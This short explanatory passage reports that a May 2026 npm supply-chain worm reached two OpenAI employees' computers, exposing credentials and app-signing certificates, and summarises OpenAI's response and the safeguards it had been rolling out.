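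OpenAI faced possible tampering when the May 2026 worm infected two employees' computers. The attackers stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Someone with those certificates could have passed off malware as a genuine OpenAI product. OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no altered software and no misuse of the certificates, which it replaced. It had already begun to make computers wait before installing new packages and check where the packages came from, but the two infected computers didn't yet have these settings. The statement covers apps, code and customer data, but not how OpenAI would detect a change to a model's weights or training data.
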